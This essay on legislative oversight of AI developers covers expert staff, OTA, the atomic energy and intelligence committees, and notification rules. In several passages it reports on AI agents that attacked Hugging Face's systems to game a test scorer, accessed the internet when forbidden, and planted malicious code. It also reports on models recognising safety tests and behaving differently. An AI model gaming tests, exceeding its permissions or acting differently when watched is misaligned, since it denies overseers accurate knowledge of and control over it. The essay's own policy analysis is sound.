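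The review of the Hugging Face attack by researchers from METR and Redwood Research shows how much outsiders can learn this way. Wijk and colleagues initially had two days at OpenAI. They pointed out problems with the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and estimate that they saw slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI let them examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This may be why members of Congress disagreed about the period the review had covered.

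The reviewers' findings also explain why the agents focused more on the automated scorer than on the test answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. A committee drafting rules for AI tests would need to know that hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

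But OpenAI controlled much of what the reviewers could tell the public. It allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to do the analysis.

The victim of an incident is another useful source. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. She also noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. A committee can question a victim without the developer's permission, though the victim sees only what happened on its own computers.

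METR, which has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the reviewers but objected to OpenAI's terms, and suggested that legislation should force companies to accept investigators after sufficiently serious incidents.

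One possible model for an AI investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts to its investigations, but the board can subpoena evidence and writes the findings itself. Congress could give an AI investigator the same powers. The investigator would still need to find staff who understand the models and do not hope to work for the developers next.

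Government institutes can test models before anything goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff, but ministers created it without legislation and it depends on developers' consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the institute's accountability as adequate, partly because it publishes evaluation reports and its testing software. But if a developer refuses to provide a model before release, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament. A duty to report refusals would be a simple improvement that lets MPs know which companies to summon without revealing trade secrets.

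### What a true claim implies

Suppose an independent tester confirms a company's claim that its AI agent made no attempt to escape in 1,000 trials. The agent might still try to escape in 0.3 percent of its tasks, or about one in 333, because an agent with that rate has a 5 percent chance of making no attempts in 1,000 independent trials (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent given a million tasks a day would make about 3,000 attempts daily. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

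A busy legislator might take 1,000 trials of an AI agent without a failure as proof of safety, though someone with statistical training would quickly see that they aren't. She needs someone who works for her and can tell her what to ask next, such as how many tasks the agent performs and whether it could detect that it was being tested.

Without that help, legislators tend to ask very broad questions. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and other specialists, soon after Anthropic announced it would limit access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members raising deepfake pornography, energy use, the war with Iran and how their districts could attract AI firms. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone thought that "we might be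 simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The question was reasonable, but the answer gave him nothing to check or vote on. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us but that the government should fund safety research.

At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, and none of them could, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that even a 1 percent risk would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports.

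Dwyer's answer was frustrating but probably honest. Toner had told the Senate two years earlier that there was no agreed scientific method for measuring such risks, so the council could not have checked a number if Dwyer had given one. Dwyer also told members that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that it can keep them under human control. Members could follow up by asking to see the written case for OpenAI's newest model and asking who outside the company had reviewed it.

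### The experts Congress employs

Congress used to have an office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. When a committee requested a study, OTA's staff consulted panels of outside experts and set out policy options, usually without recommending one. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* contrasts this deeper technical work with that of two other congressional agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) answered members' questions quickly.

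OTA produced nearly 750 publications. In 1995 it had a $22 million budget and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*. Some counts give 143 staff, probably because they leave out temporary employees. Republicans, who had just won control of Congress after promising to cut congressional staff, stopped funding the office, and it closed that September. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that CRS could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Critics also complained that OTA's studies took too long, and some conservatives resented its sceptical work on missile defence in the 1980s. Supporters said one OTA report had saved enough public money to run the office for a century.

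Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill with $6 million for this, but the full House never voted on that bill, and the final spending law left the money out. The best argument for revival is that no other body fully took over OTA's work. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts only 16 technology assessments by GAO from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year.

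Opponents of reviving OTA reply that GAO has since built up its own capacity. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology office, with plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. In a study for Congress that year, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and creating a congressional science and technology adviser. This is weak evidence against reviving OTA, because the academy did not evaluate that option, according to the same CRS report.

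| Body | Year | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1995 | around 200 | $22m ($37m in 2019 dollars) |
| CRS | 2019 | 543 | $125m |
| CRS | 2024 | about 600 | $136m |
| GAO | 2019 | 3,250 | $589m |
| GAO | 2024 | about 3,500 | $812m |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can explain AI to a committee but usually cannot find out what a developer has not disclosed, because it has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to a private company's. Congress kept GAO's budget at about $812 million for 2026, after House appropriators had proposed cutting it roughly in half, but most of its staff audit federal programmes, and its technology analysts cover subjects ranging from vaccines to quantum computing.

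A revived OTA would have the same difficulty unless Congress gave it access to developers. It would also need to work much faster than the old one, because a study that took eighteen months would describe models that companies had already replaced. OTA could still be useful on questions that change more slowly, such as how to test for dangerous abilities or what an audit should include. At $37 million in 2019 dollars, it would also be cheap by the AI industry's standards.

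European parliaments set up similar offices after OTA, and theirs survived. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, set up in 1989, writes short briefings for both houses, many only a few pages long. The European Parliament's STOA, a panel of 27 members, commissions studies from outside researchers. Both bodies are small, and neither can compel a company to reveal anything. Their short, regular briefings suit a fast-moving subject better than OTA's long studies did, but both bodies rely mostly on published work and on experts who agree to talk.

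Congress also borrows experts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same with technologists since 2016. Fellows can read a technical paper and are usually available within months, but most leave after a year or two. Many are paid by someone other than Congress. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AI fellows who worked in Senate offices. Companies were therefore paying for some of the expertise Congress used to make laws about them, though this does not show that the fellows favoured their funders.

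### Lobbying as a subsidy

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff developed a theory of why companies offer such help. They argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, though people often assume that lobbyists try to change legislators' minds or buy their votes. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff to work on them all, so lobbyists give research, draft text and political intelligence to those who share their clients' aims.

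In a simplified version of their model, a senator's office has 100 hours a week to split between faster permits for data centres and accident reporting by AI developers. Each hour produces one unit of progress on either issue, and she spends 50 hours on each. An industry lobbyist then offers an hour of expert work for every hour her office spends on permits. If she keeps the same timetable, she makes 100 units of progress on permits and 50 on accident reporting. She may also move some hours to permits, since an hour there achieves twice as much. Permits advance much faster, even though her opinions have not changed and nobody has lied to her.

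Lupia and McCubbins describe a different problem, in which an informant may mislead a legislator because their goals differ. Here the informant and the legislator share a goal, so the information can be accurate, but the subsidy distorts what Congress works on. Penalties for lying would not correct that distortion. More staff for every member would, because legislators who disagree with the industry would then depend less on outside help.

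Unions, universities and safety groups also subsidize legislators, and some employ excellent researchers. But they cannot supply what only a developer's staff know, such as how an unreleased model behaved in last week's tests. A senator who wants stricter rules than the developers do therefore has less information to work with than a colleague who wants the rules the developers prefer. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their most advanced products need regulation, but the theory suggests that developers will help most with the kinds of regulation they like.

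### What insiders can add

Former employees can supply some of this knowledge without the company's approval. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from Toner and three people who had worked for AI developers or large technology companies (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). One of them, William Saunders, had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. He said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A committee could check such a claim by asking for access records or security audit results.

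Toner said that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do, when it should have been the other way around. Outsiders rarely see such pressures. In a podcast earlier that year, she said OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Even the board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive had not guaranteed it basic information about the company.

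Three former employees of AI developers testified in New York in 2026: Jacob Coxon from Anthropic, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. He understands the technology better than almost any legislator, but this was a forecast, and others with similar experience disagree. He also described a company culture of moving fast and fixing things later. This was easier to investigate, because council members could ask him for examples and then ask Anthropic for the relevant records.

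Most of the companies' witnesses were further from the technical work. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. A committee that wants to compare a former engineer's account with the company's should ask the company to send an engineer too.

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months, and confidentiality agreements may discourage them from giving details. Insiders who volunteer to testify are also more likely to be alarmed than those who don't, so three worried witnesses are not a representative sample of staff. Menin invited current and former employees to come forward openly or confidentially, and the council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines their companies pay. Current employees would be especially valuable because they can say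 which documents exist.

### When disclosure stops helping

Relying on any of these sources assumes that someone on the legislators' side can understand the information. Rost argues that this assumption becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. He distinguishes six kinds of opacity, or reasons why overseers cannot see what they need to.

| Kind of opacity | Example | Does disclosure help? |
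|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps secret how its software scores criminal defendants | Yes |
| Complexity | One US regulator has authorized more than 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical standards bodies decide what "fairness" requires under the EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Inspectors can count nuclear centrifuges but not an AI model's abilities | No |
| Adversarial | A model recognises a test and behaves differently | No |
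| Self-referential | A developer writes, runs and interprets its own safety tests | No |

The adversarial case is the most worrying for legislators. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can recognise safety tests with close to 80 percent accuracy, and argues that even an evaluator with full access to a model's weights and training logs might be unable to predict how that model will behave in use. Disclosure resolves ordinary information asymmetry, but here the committee, and perhaps the developer too, could remain uncertain even after the developer had handed over everything.

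Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that oversight depends on a condition that theories of government rarely state. Delegation works when the people who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. They don't need to follow all its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record, and an agent far more capable than they are could make even that impossible.

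Rost offers these patterns as hypotheses. He rated the six arrangements himself, on six criteria each, and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers scored worst, but they also have the weakest legal design, so we cannot tell from his comparison whether capable AI or weak rules caused the failures. Little of the pattern remains when he excludes these commitments.

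Legislators can also fix self-referential opacity, a problem in the table that disclosure cannot fix. It exists because nobody outside the company has the authority to test its models, and a law could give someone that authority. Not every decision requires a full understanding of the technology. Rost notes that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works inside. A legislature could go further and require the developer to prove that a model is safe enough before using it, so that uncertainty would count against release. Members of Congress would not need to understand neural networks to impose this requirement, though it might delay useful models.

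### Judging between experts

Another reply is that legislators need only decide which experts to believe. Juries do this when two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: how well the experts answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their qualifications, whether they have interests that might bias them, and whether they have been right before.

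This works best when the experts disagree, have separate evidence and can question each other. Congressional hearings often meet none of these conditions. Witnesses read prepared statements, members take turns of about five minutes, and the developer may hold all the data. If METR and a company's safety team both rely on transcripts the company selected, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A committee could help by giving two independent teams access to the same model and publishing where their findings differ.

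Track records are also harder to use for the gravest risks. Legislators can check whether someone correctly predicted that agents would escape from tests, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction. Legislators can reasonably give more weight to people who correctly predicted smaller, observable events, although those people may still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe.

### AI tools for committee staff

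AI could also help staff handle the volume of records. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that governments have faced a "capability-accountability trap" since the railways, in which they need expert agencies to manage complicated technology, but that expertise makes the agencies' decisions hard for Congress, courts and the public to understand. Caputo thinks AI could ease this trade-off by translating technical material, identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion and letting overseers query huge records with few resources. In one of his examples, a federal agency took three years to change a single air pollution limit and had to process 700,000 comments.

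Caputo writes about agencies, which generally have to give reasons for their rules and keep a record that courts can review. Companies have no such general duty. AI makes documents easier to understand, but a committee would first have to obtain a developer's records, and AI does little to help with that.

The Hugging Face review was an unusually demanding test of this idea. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers say the job would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. But one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent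 didn't make clear that an attempt to plant malicious code was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. A committee would face a similar conflict of interest if it used a developer's own model to investigate that developer.

Committee staff will probably use these tools anyway. The House announced in September 2025 that up to 6,000 of its employees would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which runs largely on OpenAI's models. Staff could run the same search with models from two companies not under investigation, and read the original documents behind every important finding. They could also test each tool on records they have already read closely, to see how much it misses. Sensitive records would need to stay on computers that Congress controls, since a developer is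 unlikely to hand over its test logs if a competitor's servers will process them.

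## Committees built for secret and dangerous technology

Members of Congress who oversee AI developers face both secrecy and technical difficulty. Their predecessors faced the same problems when overseeing nuclear weapons and espionage, and they created specialised committees that could see information other members could not. The nuclear committee became extremely powerful but used much of that power to promote the technology it oversaw. The intelligence committees have had trouble influencing the agencies they oversee.

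### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The same law created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme from the army. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. It averaged about 20 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, while a separate 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Members could keep their other committee seats, and some stayed for decades, including Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who served from 1946 to 1974.

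The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work, and ordered every other agency to give the committee any information on atomic energy it requested. Members of other committees had no such right. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where it kept them, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

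Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent both chambers the same text. If the chambers still passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise themselves. They had to do this for only four of the Commission's annual authorization bills in about twenty years. From 1951, the Commission also had to submit some decisions to the committee, starting with exchanges of secret data with other countries, and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block them. A new committee could not have this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to overturn such decisions. But Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait, which gives members time to object.

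The committee was fairly passive until 1949, and its authority depended on members willing to fight for it. In the mid-1950s the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information he regarded as confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson opposed him bitterly, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them he shared the committee's view of how to run the Commission. No committee has that kind of power over the chief executive of an AI company.

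### Locks for nuclear weapons in Europe

The committee's influence is clearest in a decision about American nuclear weapons in Europe. In late 1960 several members inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. US law required Americans to keep custody of the warheads, but the members found that allied forces effectively held them. In a declassified transcript (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), Holifield, then the chairman, called the American role "just a token custody". The members worried that spies, saboteurs or rebellious officers could get hold of a weapon.

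Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could release. The committee recommended the idea in a report to President John F. Kennedy, who halted further transfers of weapons to allied forces while officials studied the problem and government laboratories developed the lock. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records Kennedy's decision that June to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

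Kennedy's order also covered weapons held by American forces, which was more than the committee wanted. Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that locks on those weapons were unnecessary and might delay their use. The committee had therefore prompted the decision without controlling it. Holifield had an interest in crediting his committee, but Lemnitzer, who had less reason to flatter it, also told its members that their NATO recommendations had been very helpful.

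The committee found the problem because its members visited the bases and brought someone who understood the weapons. They also noticed that one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Legislators overseeing an AI developer could likewise visit with a security engineer and ask staff to show them who can copy an unreleased model.

### An overseer that promoted its industry

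Most members of the committee wanted nuclear technology to grow. In their 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal thought this sense of mission was its essential feature. The committee pushed the Commission to expand its programmes and used legislation to start projects that the executive opposed. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had over the committee. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

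The committee's structure made this bias hard to correct. Other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge its conclusions and had no rival bill to compare with its own. Green and Rosenthal concluded that the United States would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy if ordinary committees had handled it. That is strong evidence that the committee had influence, but its influence mostly pushed the technology forward.

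By the early 1970s, more members of Congress were worried about reactor safety, and critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 1974 law abolished the Commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. Other congressional committees took over parts of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's work, and the joint committee's members disagreed about whether it should cover all forms of energy. The Democratic majority in the House stripped the committee of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

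Congress kept the duty to inform, however. *Public Law 95-110* (1977) required the Secretary of Energy and the new nuclear regulator to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work "fully and currently informed", so no single committee would again have a monopoly on the information.

### The intelligence committees

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the US intelligence agencies. It uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal opening of mail, and spying on American political activists. Until then, Congress had mostly left oversight of the agencies to a handful of senior members who asked few questions. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977.

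Both committees work mostly in closed session. Members can see classified information because of the office they hold, while staff must pass background checks. The president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, wording also used in the atomic energy law. He must approve each covert action in writing and normally report it to the committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

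Such a narrow briefing can leave members without the help they need to understand what they hear. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one about a secret surveillance programme. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer about it, and he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully.

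The committees' members also cannot freely tell the public what they learn. The Senate committee can vote to disclose classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Speech or Debate Clause protects a senator who reads a secret aloud in the chamber, though colleagues could discipline or expel him. From 2011 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of surveillance law, but he could not say what it was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden had the information and wanted to act, but secrecy kept him from winning public support.

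### Why Zegart thinks the committees are weak

The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress had limited its own ability to oversee intelligence agencies, and she blamed the institution more than particular parties or people. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, she identified two main deficiencies: limited expertise and weak power over budgets.

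Few members have worked in intelligence before joining, and they can learn little about secret programmes from outside the committee. Both chambers originally limited how long most members could serve, which meant some had to leave just as they were becoming useful. The Senate committee later dropped its limit, according to the national security think tank CNAS (2019). Zegart still considered Senate oversight weak years later, so longer service had not been enough.

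The intelligence committees can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but the appropriations committees decide how much money it gets, so the agency can ask the appropriators to protect it. Both chambers have repeatedly refused to give the intelligence committees power over appropriations, according to Mother Jones' summary of Zegart's argument. Members of other committees had little reason to support a change that would reduce their own power.

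Zegart traced both deficiencies to electoral incentives and fights over committee turf. Members can show voters a new road they secured, but they may not be allowed to mention the months they spent examining a satellite programme. Zegart therefore concluded that the system suited individual legislators seeking re-election but served the national interest badly.

Other observers see overlapping committees as a strength because more members learn about activities hidden from the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. They also say that changes to House and Senate rules since 2001 have given the intelligence committees more authority. In a generally admiring review, *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, Anderson (2011) noted that the book barely describes how oversight operates under the law. This gap matters because a committee's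 legal powers affect what a motivated member can do. But the Wyden and Rockefeller cases suggest that the law itself created some of the weakness in oversight.

Budget power matters less for AI developers, which get most of their money from outside government. Zegart's point about expertise applies directly to them. Her point about electoral reward applies only partly, because AI companies are well known and voters have opinions about them. But a member would still get little public credit for spending months reading confidential test records.

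### Germany's commissioner for the armed forces

Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces investigates the military on parliament's behalf and serves for five years. The whole Bundestag formally elects the commissioner, but the defence committee can nominate a candidate, and Saideman and colleagues say the committee makes the choice. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior. The commissioner can visit any unit unannounced and demand information and files from the defence ministry.

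The ministry can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. The minister or the minister's deputy must make that decision personally and defend it before the defence committee. The commissioner cannot give the army orders, but reports to the Bundestag every year and also investigates when the Bundestag or the committee asks. The office combines routine inspection with a way for soldiers to raise complaints, and its findings go to people who can question the minister.

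A similar commissioner for AI could take confidential complaints from developers' staff, inspect their test records and report to a committee. This would add expertise, since the commissioner's engineers, unlike legislators, could work on AI full time. But the German commissioner investigates part of the state, while an AI commissioner would investigate private companies. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law giving the commissioner access to them, and an inspector might need a warrant if a company refused entry. The commissioner could not punish anyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give the job of carrying out the law to an official it can remove.

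### A 72-hour rule for autonomous cyber weapons

Committees and commissioners both need to know when to start asking questions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber weapons. The rule would cover systems that can start an offensive operation without a person approving each attack, if the operation could affect civilian infrastructure. It would not cover defensive tools or accidents at companies such as OpenAI.

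The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the deployment and assessed whether it was proportionate. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable harm to others. Because officials could easily write a misleading summary, the oversight body could hold a closed session to question the technical staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping a false story consistent under repeated questioning is harder than writing one down. They admit that nobody has directly tested this in classified oversight.

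The researchers scored six existing bodies on five criteria: legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a mandate covering AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had at least some legal access to secrets and could meet in closed session. But they concluded that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today.

| Body | Access to secrets | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
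|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| India's defence committee | No | It has no right to classified briefings |
| Germany's intelligence control panel | Partly, as the government can refuse | It does not oversee the armed forces' cyber units |
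| France's intelligence delegation | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia's intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, including proposed ones |

Malik and colleagues say they first read the scores as encouraging, but changed their minds when they asked a sixth question, whether each body could receive material on a particular ongoing operation. Their conclusion depends on this question rather than on the scores, and therefore on how they read the statutes. The British and Australian provisions they quote support them well. They are less sure about Germany and France, where they know of no case that has tested the law on a military cyber operation.

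As a check, the researchers had a large language model score the same bodies in three separate runs. All three runs gave the same answer as the researchers on the sixth question, that only the US committees qualified. But the model's scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53 percent of cases and varied widely between runs on which bodies could compel evidence. Three runs of one model may also repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent lawyers would be.

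The paper also overstates the gap in US law when it says that Congress gets only quarterly briefings on the military's offensive cyber operations. Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. This notice concerns a particular operation, but it comes afterwards, so it does not do everything the proposal asks for. The broader claim that no legislature has ever reviewed such a weapon in advance is also hard to establish from three case studies, particularly since two concern Russia and China and any briefing would probably have been secret.

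The paper's most useful suggestion comes from Canada, which was not among the six. A Canadian minister can stop a national security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify at the start, so that someone outside the government has a record even if the review has to wait.

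### What would start the clock for a developer

The effect of a similar rule for AI developers would depend on which event triggered it. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI's staff linked the Hugging Face attack to their own agents, the company would have had until 23 July 2026 to notify Congress. It made the incident public two days before that, so the rule would have changed almost nothing. If the 72 hours had started with the forbidden internet access in late May, a committee would have received a notice by early June, more than five weeks before the attack.

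An early trigger would also produce many notices about events that turn out to be harmless. Even OpenAI's staff misjudged the May warning, so a committee without technical staff might have filed the notice without following up. Members would need someone to sort the notices and ask the company about the worrying ones.

The rule should not let a company postpone notification by avoiding a decision. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own proposal, a government could avoid notifying anyone by never formally establishing who was responsible. They recommend tying the duty to the authorization of a weapon. For a developer, the equivalent would be an observable event, such as an agent crossing a network boundary or staff starting to use a new model internally. A general duty to keep a committee informed is easier to evade. Even the powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained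 that the Defense Department had not given it adequate information on NATO arrangements, although the law required this.

### One AI committee or several

After the attacks of September 2001, the 9/11 Commission recommended that Congress consider reviving the joint committee model for intelligence, but Congress did not. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) quotes a senior Republican Senate aide as saying that nobody wants to serve on a joint committee, and that one for intelligence would weaken oversight.

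An exclusive committee would be even harder to set up for AI. In 1946 the government controlled nearly all nuclear technology, and few members of Congress knew much about it. AI affects copyright, exports, schools and weapons, and the committees that handle those subjects would resist giving them up. A joint committee with the old membership rule would also tie easily. If different parties controlled the House and the Senate, each party could have nine members, five from one chamber and four from the other. The atomic energy committee never had this problem because one party always controlled both chambers while it existed.

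The House has tried less ambitious arrangements. In February 2024 its leaders created a task force on AI with twelve members from each party. It published 89 recommendations that December, but it could not issue subpoenas or send bills to the House, and it ended with that Congress. The select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which helped question Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is a stronger model. The House voted 365 to 65 to create it in January 2023. It can investigate, but other committees handle legislation.

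A select committee on AI with the same powers could hire specialists and keep them working on one subject, while the existing committees kept their bills. Those committees could also act if the select committee grew too close to the industry. It would be less powerful than the atomic energy committee, and the House would have to renew it every two years. A permanent committee, which Australian legislators have requested, would avoid the uncertainty of renewal.

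An AI committee would need some closed sessions, since a public hearing on how to steal a model could help thieves. But a company's wish for confidentiality is not a state secret, and a committee that accepted every such request would end up in Wyden's position. The committee could publish a summary of each closed session by a fixed date and let any member of Congress read the full record under supervision. Closed sessions also leak. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey recalls a secret session in February 1960, attended by executive officials, that a New York newspaper described the next morning.

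Long service builds expertise, but it also gives members time to become attached to the industry they oversee. Holifield's 28 years on the atomic energy committee helped him recognise token custody, but for most of that time the committee wanted more reactors. Term limits would reduce this risk, but they would also reduce the expertise that Zegart found lacking. It might be better to let members stay but guarantee the minority its own technical staff and the right to call critics of the industry as witnesses. The committee could also bar its staff from working for a developer for a few years after they leave, though this would make it harder to hire good engineers.

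## Why legislators investigate or look away

A committee with subpoena power and expert staff may still do very little, because its members decide how to spend their time. A member who spends a week on an AI developer's test records has a week less for constituents, fundraising or a bill. Whether she investigates depends largely on what she and her party expect to get from it.

### What a member gains from an inquiry

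*Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), by the political scientist David Mayhew, is the best-known account of these motives. Mayhew assumed, as a simplification, that members of Congress care only about re-election. He concluded that they would make their names known, claim credit for benefits to particular people, and take positions that voters like. A televised hearing lets a member become better known and take a popular position even if nothing comes of it. Reading a developer's incident log does not help her with any of the three unless she finds a scandal.

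Suppose that checking one quarterly log takes a subcommittee's staff 300 hours and has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing something that journalists will report. A hearing on a breach that is already in the news might take the same 300 hours and would almost certainly get coverage, so it is about 20 times as efficient a way to get publicity. Checking the log might do the public more good, because staff could spot a problem before it hurts anyone, but voters rarely notice accidents that were prevented.

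In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Members of Congress who oversee companies differ from presidents who hand out money, but they have the same trouble getting credit for prevention.

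Congress's interest in Nvidia grew in a similar way. Members had worried for years about American chips reaching China. Then, on 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. He testified to House committees on 1 December, 33 days after the first story. Members could have asked him most of their questions about export controls long before, but the scandal gave them more incentive to do so.

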